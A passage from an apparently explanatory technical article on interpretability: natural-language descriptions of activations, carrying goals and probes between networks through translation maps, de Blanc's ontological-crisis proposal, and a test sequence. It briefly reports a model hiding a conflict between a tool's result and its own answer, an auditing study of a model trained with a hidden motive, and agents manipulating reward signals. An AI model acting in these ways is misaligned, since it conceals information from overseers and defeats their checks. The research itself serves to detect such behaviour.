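Deleting true claims from a description also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to use for judging individual claims. When the researchers described the activations at each of the last ten tokens of a text, claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But a consistent code would recur too, so checking for repetition is better at exposing random inventions than systematic errors.

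The strongest evidence for the method comes from findings that the researchers confirmed without it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that, even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the model had decided that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

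In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An analysis that used a different method to find which internal features influenced the output supported this.

Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Anthropic reports that an automated investigator identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them. The investigator did not have the training data that created the motive. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it could have learned about the motive from its own weights as well as from the activation. The result is just as useful to an investigator, but it is weaker evidence that the descriptions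 reflect what the activation contains.

Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions can also bring out information that a model fails to report when asked directly. Qwen3-8B guessed the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It was more accurate from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself for nearly all of the 32 ways of asking. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this advantage may not extend to stronger models.

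The researchers also rewarded the verbalizer for claims that a language model judged true and penalized it for claims judged false. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims but became vague. For a passage about a Korean language program's event, it described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Applying the reward only during the last 50 iterations made claims substantially more accurate without much vagueness, but the verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

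With training on the round trip alone, scores on all the tests improved during the first 100 iterations. Scores for identifying a book's period and for describing how the model had solved a math problem later declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. The version with the lowest round-trip error could therefore produce less useful descriptions than an earlier one.

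## Whether a goal or concept survives translation

Instead of describing a concept in words, one can carry it from one network to another. Let $u$ be a score defined on A's representations. It might measure how truthful a text is, or how desirable a situation is, in which case it represents a goal. The return translator extends it to B:

$$v(y) = u(g(y)).$$

This takes one of B's vectors, translates it into A's space and applies the original score there.

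### What the round trip guarantees

Suppose $u$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and $x$ comes back from its round trip with an error of at most $e$. Then

$$|v(f(x)) - u(x)| = |u(g(f(x))) - u(x)| \le L\,\lVert g(f(x)) - x \rVert \le L e .$$

In the first worked example, $f$ turned $(3, 1)$ into $(-1, 3)$ and $g$ returned it as $(2.7, 1)$, so $e = 0.3$. If $u(x) = 2x_1$, then $L = 2$. The original vector scores 6 and its translation scores 5.4, a difference of 0.6, which is the largest the bound allows.

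But the bound covers only translations, and in practice $v$ will mostly score B's own vectors. For those,

$$|v(b(s)) - u(a(s))| \le L\,\lVert g(b(s)) - a(s) \rVert ,$$

and the right-hand side depends on correspondence. With the backwards quarter turn, the translation $(1, -3)$ gets exactly the right score, 6. B's own vector for the same photograph is $(-1, 3)$, and it gets −6. If $u$ were a goal, B would avoid what A seeks.

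Even a close match between $f(a(s))$ and $b(s)$ isn't enough if $g$ is steep. If the two vectors are at most $c$ apart and $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $K$, then

$$\lVert g(b(s)) - a(s) \rVert \le K c + e .$$

In the hidden-channel example, $g$ multiplied the second entry by 100, so $K = 100$. The translations were typically only about 0.014 from B's own vectors, but that still makes $Kc$ about 1.4. A score based on $x_2$ would be useless on B's own vectors.

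The round trip from A also doesn't check states of B that $f$ never produces. Suppose again that $f$ appends a zero to A's two entries and $g$ deletes B's third entry. Then $v$ gives $(1, 2, 5)$ and $(1, 2, 0)$ the same score, whatever the third entry records. Redefining $g$ for vectors whose third entry isn't zero could change $v$ there without affecting any round trip from A. This is a serious problem if a system chooses its actions to make $v$ large, because doing so may lead it to states where $v$ is arbitrary.

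### A verdict that depends on a small difference

In the earlier example, A's third entry was 1 for texts that report a penicillin allergy and 0 for all others. Suppose A uses 0.01 instead of 1. To turn this entry into a 0-or-1 verdict, $u$ has to multiply it by 100, so $L = 100$. An error of 0.01 can then change the verdict by 1, which reverses it.

A round trip that always returned 0 for this entry would erase every report of an allergy but barely lower the fraction of variance explained.

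The bound describes the worst case. For a linear score $u(x) = w \cdot x$, $L$ is the length of $w$, and only the part of the error that lies along $w$ changes the score. An error of length 0.01 in a random direction in 768 dimensions would typically change the score by only about 0.04. However, training on squared error tends to fit low-variance directions poorly, so the error may well lie along $w$. It is better to measure $u(g(f(x))) - u(x)$ directly on the inputs where the score matters.

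A verdict with a hard threshold has no finite $L$, because a tiny change at the threshold can flip it. But for each input $x$, the verdict is guaranteed to stay the same if the round-trip error is smaller than the distance from $x$ to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.005 in the allergy example, any error below 0.005 leaves the verdict unchanged.

### De Blanc's proposal for changing world models

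Carrying a goal through a return map is an older idea. De Blanc (2011) proposed it in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* for agents that replace their model of the world. Suppose an agent aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer use that definition to evaluate a state. Defining the goal by a reward signal would avoid this, but de Blanc objects that the signal is only a proxy for changes in the world and that the agent may try to manipulate it.

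The proposal covers models with a finite number of hidden states. After each action, the model moves to a new state and produces a sensor reading, both with known probabilities. The old model is A and the new one is B. $T_A^m$ and $T_B^m$ are their transition matrices for action $m$, and $S_A$ and $S_B$ contain the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The translator $g$ turns a state of B into a probability distribution over A's states, and $f$ does the reverse. The new utility of a state in B is the average of the old utilities of A's states, weighted by the probabilities that $g$ gives them.

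De Blanc chooses $f$ and $g$ so that each model can simulate the other. As the paper describes the criterion in words, they should minimize

$$\sum_m \Big[ D(T_B^m \,\Vert\, f\,T_A^m\,g) + D(T_A^m \,\Vert\, g\,T_B^m f) \Big] + D(S_B \,\Vert\, S_A\,g) + D(S_A \,\Vert\, S_B f),$$

where $D$ adds up the KL divergences for all starting states. The first term translates a state of B into A, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the prediction back, and compares it with B's own prediction. The last two terms require corresponding states to give similar sensor readings. (The paper's printed formula has $f S_A g$ in place of $S_A g$, and makes a similar change in the last term. This is presumably a mistake, since the matrices in the paper's own example don't have the right sizes for it.)

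There is no separate cycle loss, but if the agent had an action that left every state unchanged, that action's terms would be $D(I \Vert fg) + D(I \Vert gf)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. These terms penalize round trips that don't return to the starting state. The more important difference from cycle consistency is that both models share actions and sensor readings, which help show which states correspond. For example, a map that reversed left and right would have perfect round trips but would predict the wrong result of moving left. However, if exchanging two rooms left all the matrices unchanged, a goal of reaching one could still be translated into a goal of reaching the other.

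De Blanc tested the criterion on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches from random starting points matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and assigned the new center square to each of the two old middle squares about half the time. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, as one would hope.

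This goal was easy to translate because the sensors identify the right end. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, the same $g$ would have given the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square 0.503. De Blanc notes that round trips nearly recover the starting state, but the new middle square returns to itself with probability only 0.276, since four squares can't represent five separately.

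De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. De Blanc leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and new sensors or motors, and also questions whether uncertainty about which model is right should be separate from uncertainty about the state within a model. An alternative would be a single model in which only some states have utilities, and the agent would have to generalize from those to the rest.

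*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead defines a linear translation between ontologies by requiring, in the notation used here, that $g(b(s)) = a(s)$ for every $s$. This exact correspondence makes $v(b(s))$ equal to $u(a(s))$ for any score $u$.

### Running B's later layers on the translation

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested stitching between language models of different sizes from the same family. They trained affine translators (a matrix plus a constant vector) on matched activations, with an added penalty for round-trip error. The table shows the loss for predicting the next token, where lower is better. In the third column, the small model processes the text up to a middle or later layer, and the large model finishes from the translated activation. In the last column,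 the activation is translated into the large model's space and back before the small model finishes.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small to large | Small to large and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.07 |
| Gemma 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.53 |

In all three pairs, the round trip increased the small model's loss by less than 1%. GPT-2 medium performed about as well with the translations as GPT-2 small did with the original activations, but the 9B Gemma model performed much worse with translations than either Gemma model did alone. Chen and colleagues attribute the limited performance to the weaker model and to differences in how the two models use their representations. Missing information can't explain the whole Gemma result, because the 2B model's later layers reached a loss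 of 2.52 from the same activations and 2.53 after the round trip.

A high loss shows that something is wrong, but the loss can be low even if a particular concept didn't survive, because most next-token predictions don't depend on it. Checking for the concept therefore requires comparing outputs on inputs where it should affect the answer.

### Reading a concept in B

For linear translators, it is easy to carry a probe. If $u(x) = w \cdot x$ and $g(y) = My + k$, then

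$$v(y) = (M^\top w) \cdot y + w \cdot k ,$$

so the probe in B has the weights $M^\top w$. One can test it by comparing $v(b(s))$ with labels for the same inputs.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) did this for truthfulness and sentiment with three models (LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma) of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted translators in each direction on 12,800 ordinary texts without concept labels. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where chance is 0.5. Across the six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, the carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of B's own probes. This slightly overstates their performance, because B's own probes scored close to perfect and the scale is compressed near the top. On a less compressed scale, the carried probes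 kept 65–79%.

Whether a probe transfers can depend on the texts used to fit the translator. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 language models and up to 110 ordered pairs. To choose among candidate answers, one of their tools used the direction from the average representation of incorrect answers to that of correct ones. They translated this direction with the forward map and measured how much of the accuracy gain from B's own direction the translated one recovered.

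| Texts used to fit the translator | ARC science questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems only | −66% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions from nine areas | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled candidate answers | 88% | 98% |

The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but without candidate answers. The correctness direction is meant to distinguish questions followed by right answers from questions followed by wrong ones, and the translator had seen neither. Random directions did worse than using no direction.

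Armstrong and colleagues explain the result with a property of ridge regression, the method they used to fit the translators. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda$ for large weights. Suppose the training vectors vary along the concept's direction independently of all other directions, and let $q$ be the sum of their squared deviations from the mean along it. If the two models correspond linearly, the fitted translator keeps a share

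$$\frac{q}{q + \lambda}$$

of the concept's direction. In the allergy example, suppose there are 10,000 training texts and $\lambda = 1$. If half the texts report the allergy, $q = 10{,}000 \cdot 0.25 \cdot 0.01^2 = 0.25$, and the translator keeps 20% of the direction. If only one text does, it keeps about 0.01%.

Their *coverage score* generalizes this share to any direction. Computing it requires only A's training vectors, the concept's direction and $\lambda$, so researchers can use it to anticipate a failure before collecting labels for B. Across all runs, its rank correlation with recovery was about 0.7 for correctness and 0.45 for a sentiment probe. However, it provides little information about which pairs of models correspond well, and it doesn't detect a concept that B represents in a different, nonlinear way.

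### Changing the concept in A

A probe can detect a concept that B's later layers ignore. To test whether B uses the concept, one can change it in A, translate the change, and see whether B's output changes accordingly. If the linear part of $f$ is a matrix $N$, adding $d$ to a vector in A moves its translation by $Nd$.

B's output is essential to this test because a good round trip already guarantees that the carried score will respond. If round trips from A are exact, then $MN = I$, and the change in $v$ is

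$$(M^\top w) \cdot (N d) = w \cdot (M N d) = w \cdot d .$$

This is exactly how much $u$ changed in A, even if B's later layers ignore $Nd$ completely.

Sadeghi and Becker also carried over steering directions, which they computed as the average representation of texts with the concept minus that of texts without it. They measured whether adding the direction made the model favor true answers over false ones, or positive words over negative ones. They compared the carried directions with B's own at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. The carried directions had 44–93% of the effect of B's own, and in 11 of 12 cases kept a smaller share than the carried probes did.

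Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by criteria the researchers set beforehand. Part of the loss may come from the translators, which fitted the concept texts less well than ordinary text. But the difference between reading a concept and changing the model's behavior also appeared within each model. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the model's preference between answers only 21–64% as much as the average difference did.

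In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) translated directions for words from language models into a model that also processes images. For each word, they computed the internal direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation between two models' directions on 1,446 words, then tested it on other words. In one test, they showed the image model a picture made of two dog photographs and added the translated difference "elephant minus dog" to the internal vectors for one half. Across many such tests, the model reported the new object only in the altered half 92% of the time. The success rate was 100% with the image model's own directions and 0% with a rotation fitted on wrongly matched words.

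The image model had been trained on both pictures and text. With image classifiers that had never seen text, the translated directions had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. When the language models' directions were applied to the classifiers, about two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. The intended class rose more than any closely related class in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The translation therefore preserved the general kind of object better than the specific one.

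Averages can also hide failures for particular concepts. Chen and colleagues transferred directions that make Gemma answer in another language. This worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and it tended to work better for more common languages.

These tests need controls because a large enough push in any direction can change a network's output. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) compared carried directions with random directions, directions at right angles to the real one, and directions from the wrong layer or source. Syed counted an effect as specific only if every control produced less than half of it. Armstrong and colleagues report that the carried direction changed behavior, but random directions and those at right angles changed it about as much.

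A success rate without its baseline can be equally misleading. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) quotes a study by Agarwal in which steering succeeded in 71.0% of cases with carried directions and 68.0% with B's own, but the baseline was already 65.7%. The apparent advantage of the carried directions was not statistically significant.

All of these translators were fitted on matched inputs or words, except possibly Agarwal's, whose training data these figures don't describe. The results therefore show how to test whether a concept transfers, but they don't show that it would survive a translator trained only with distribution matching and a cycle loss.

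### An order for the tests

It makes sense to begin with the tests that don't need matched data, since a failure there may make the later ones unnecessary:

1. Define $u$ and collect inputs where it matters, including rare ones, minimal pairs and cases near the threshold. Check that $u$ is correct on A's own vectors.
2. Run round trips from A on new inputs and measure the change in $u$ as well as the distance. If the change is large, refit the return map to find out whether $f$ or $g$ is responsible.
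3. Run round trips from B. If a vector doesn't return, treat $v$ as unreliable there until someone has checked it.
4. Add noise to the translations before their return and look for details that disappear while B's output stays the same.
5. Obtain matched inputs that were not used for training. Compare $f(a(s))$ with $b(s)$, and $v(b(s))$ with $u(a(s))$.
6. Run B's later layers on $f(a(s))$ and compare the decisions that depend on the concept with those B makes from $b(s)$.
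7. Change the concept in A, translate the change and measure B's output. Compare the effect with those of B's own direction, random directions and a translator fitted on shuffled pairs.

| Test | Can expose | Cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip from A, scored with $u$ | Verdicts that change on the way, distinctions that $f$ loses | Swaps, hidden channels, errors on B's states that no translation reaches |
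| Refitted return map | Whether $f$ or $g$ caused a failed trip | Swaps, hidden channels |
| Round trip from B | States that translations may not reach, distinctions that $g$ loses | Swaps, hidden channels in translations from A |
| Noise before the return | Faint hidden channels | Strong hidden channels, swaps |
| Matched inputs | Swaps, wrong verdicts on B's own vectors | Errors on kinds of input missing from the pairs, concepts that B represents but doesn't use |
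| B's later layers on the translation | Information that B can't use, errors that change its decisions | Errors that don't affect the decisions tested |
| Changing the concept in A | Concepts that $v$ detects but B's output doesn't depend on | Wrong verdicts on B's unchanged vectors, side effects that nobody measures |
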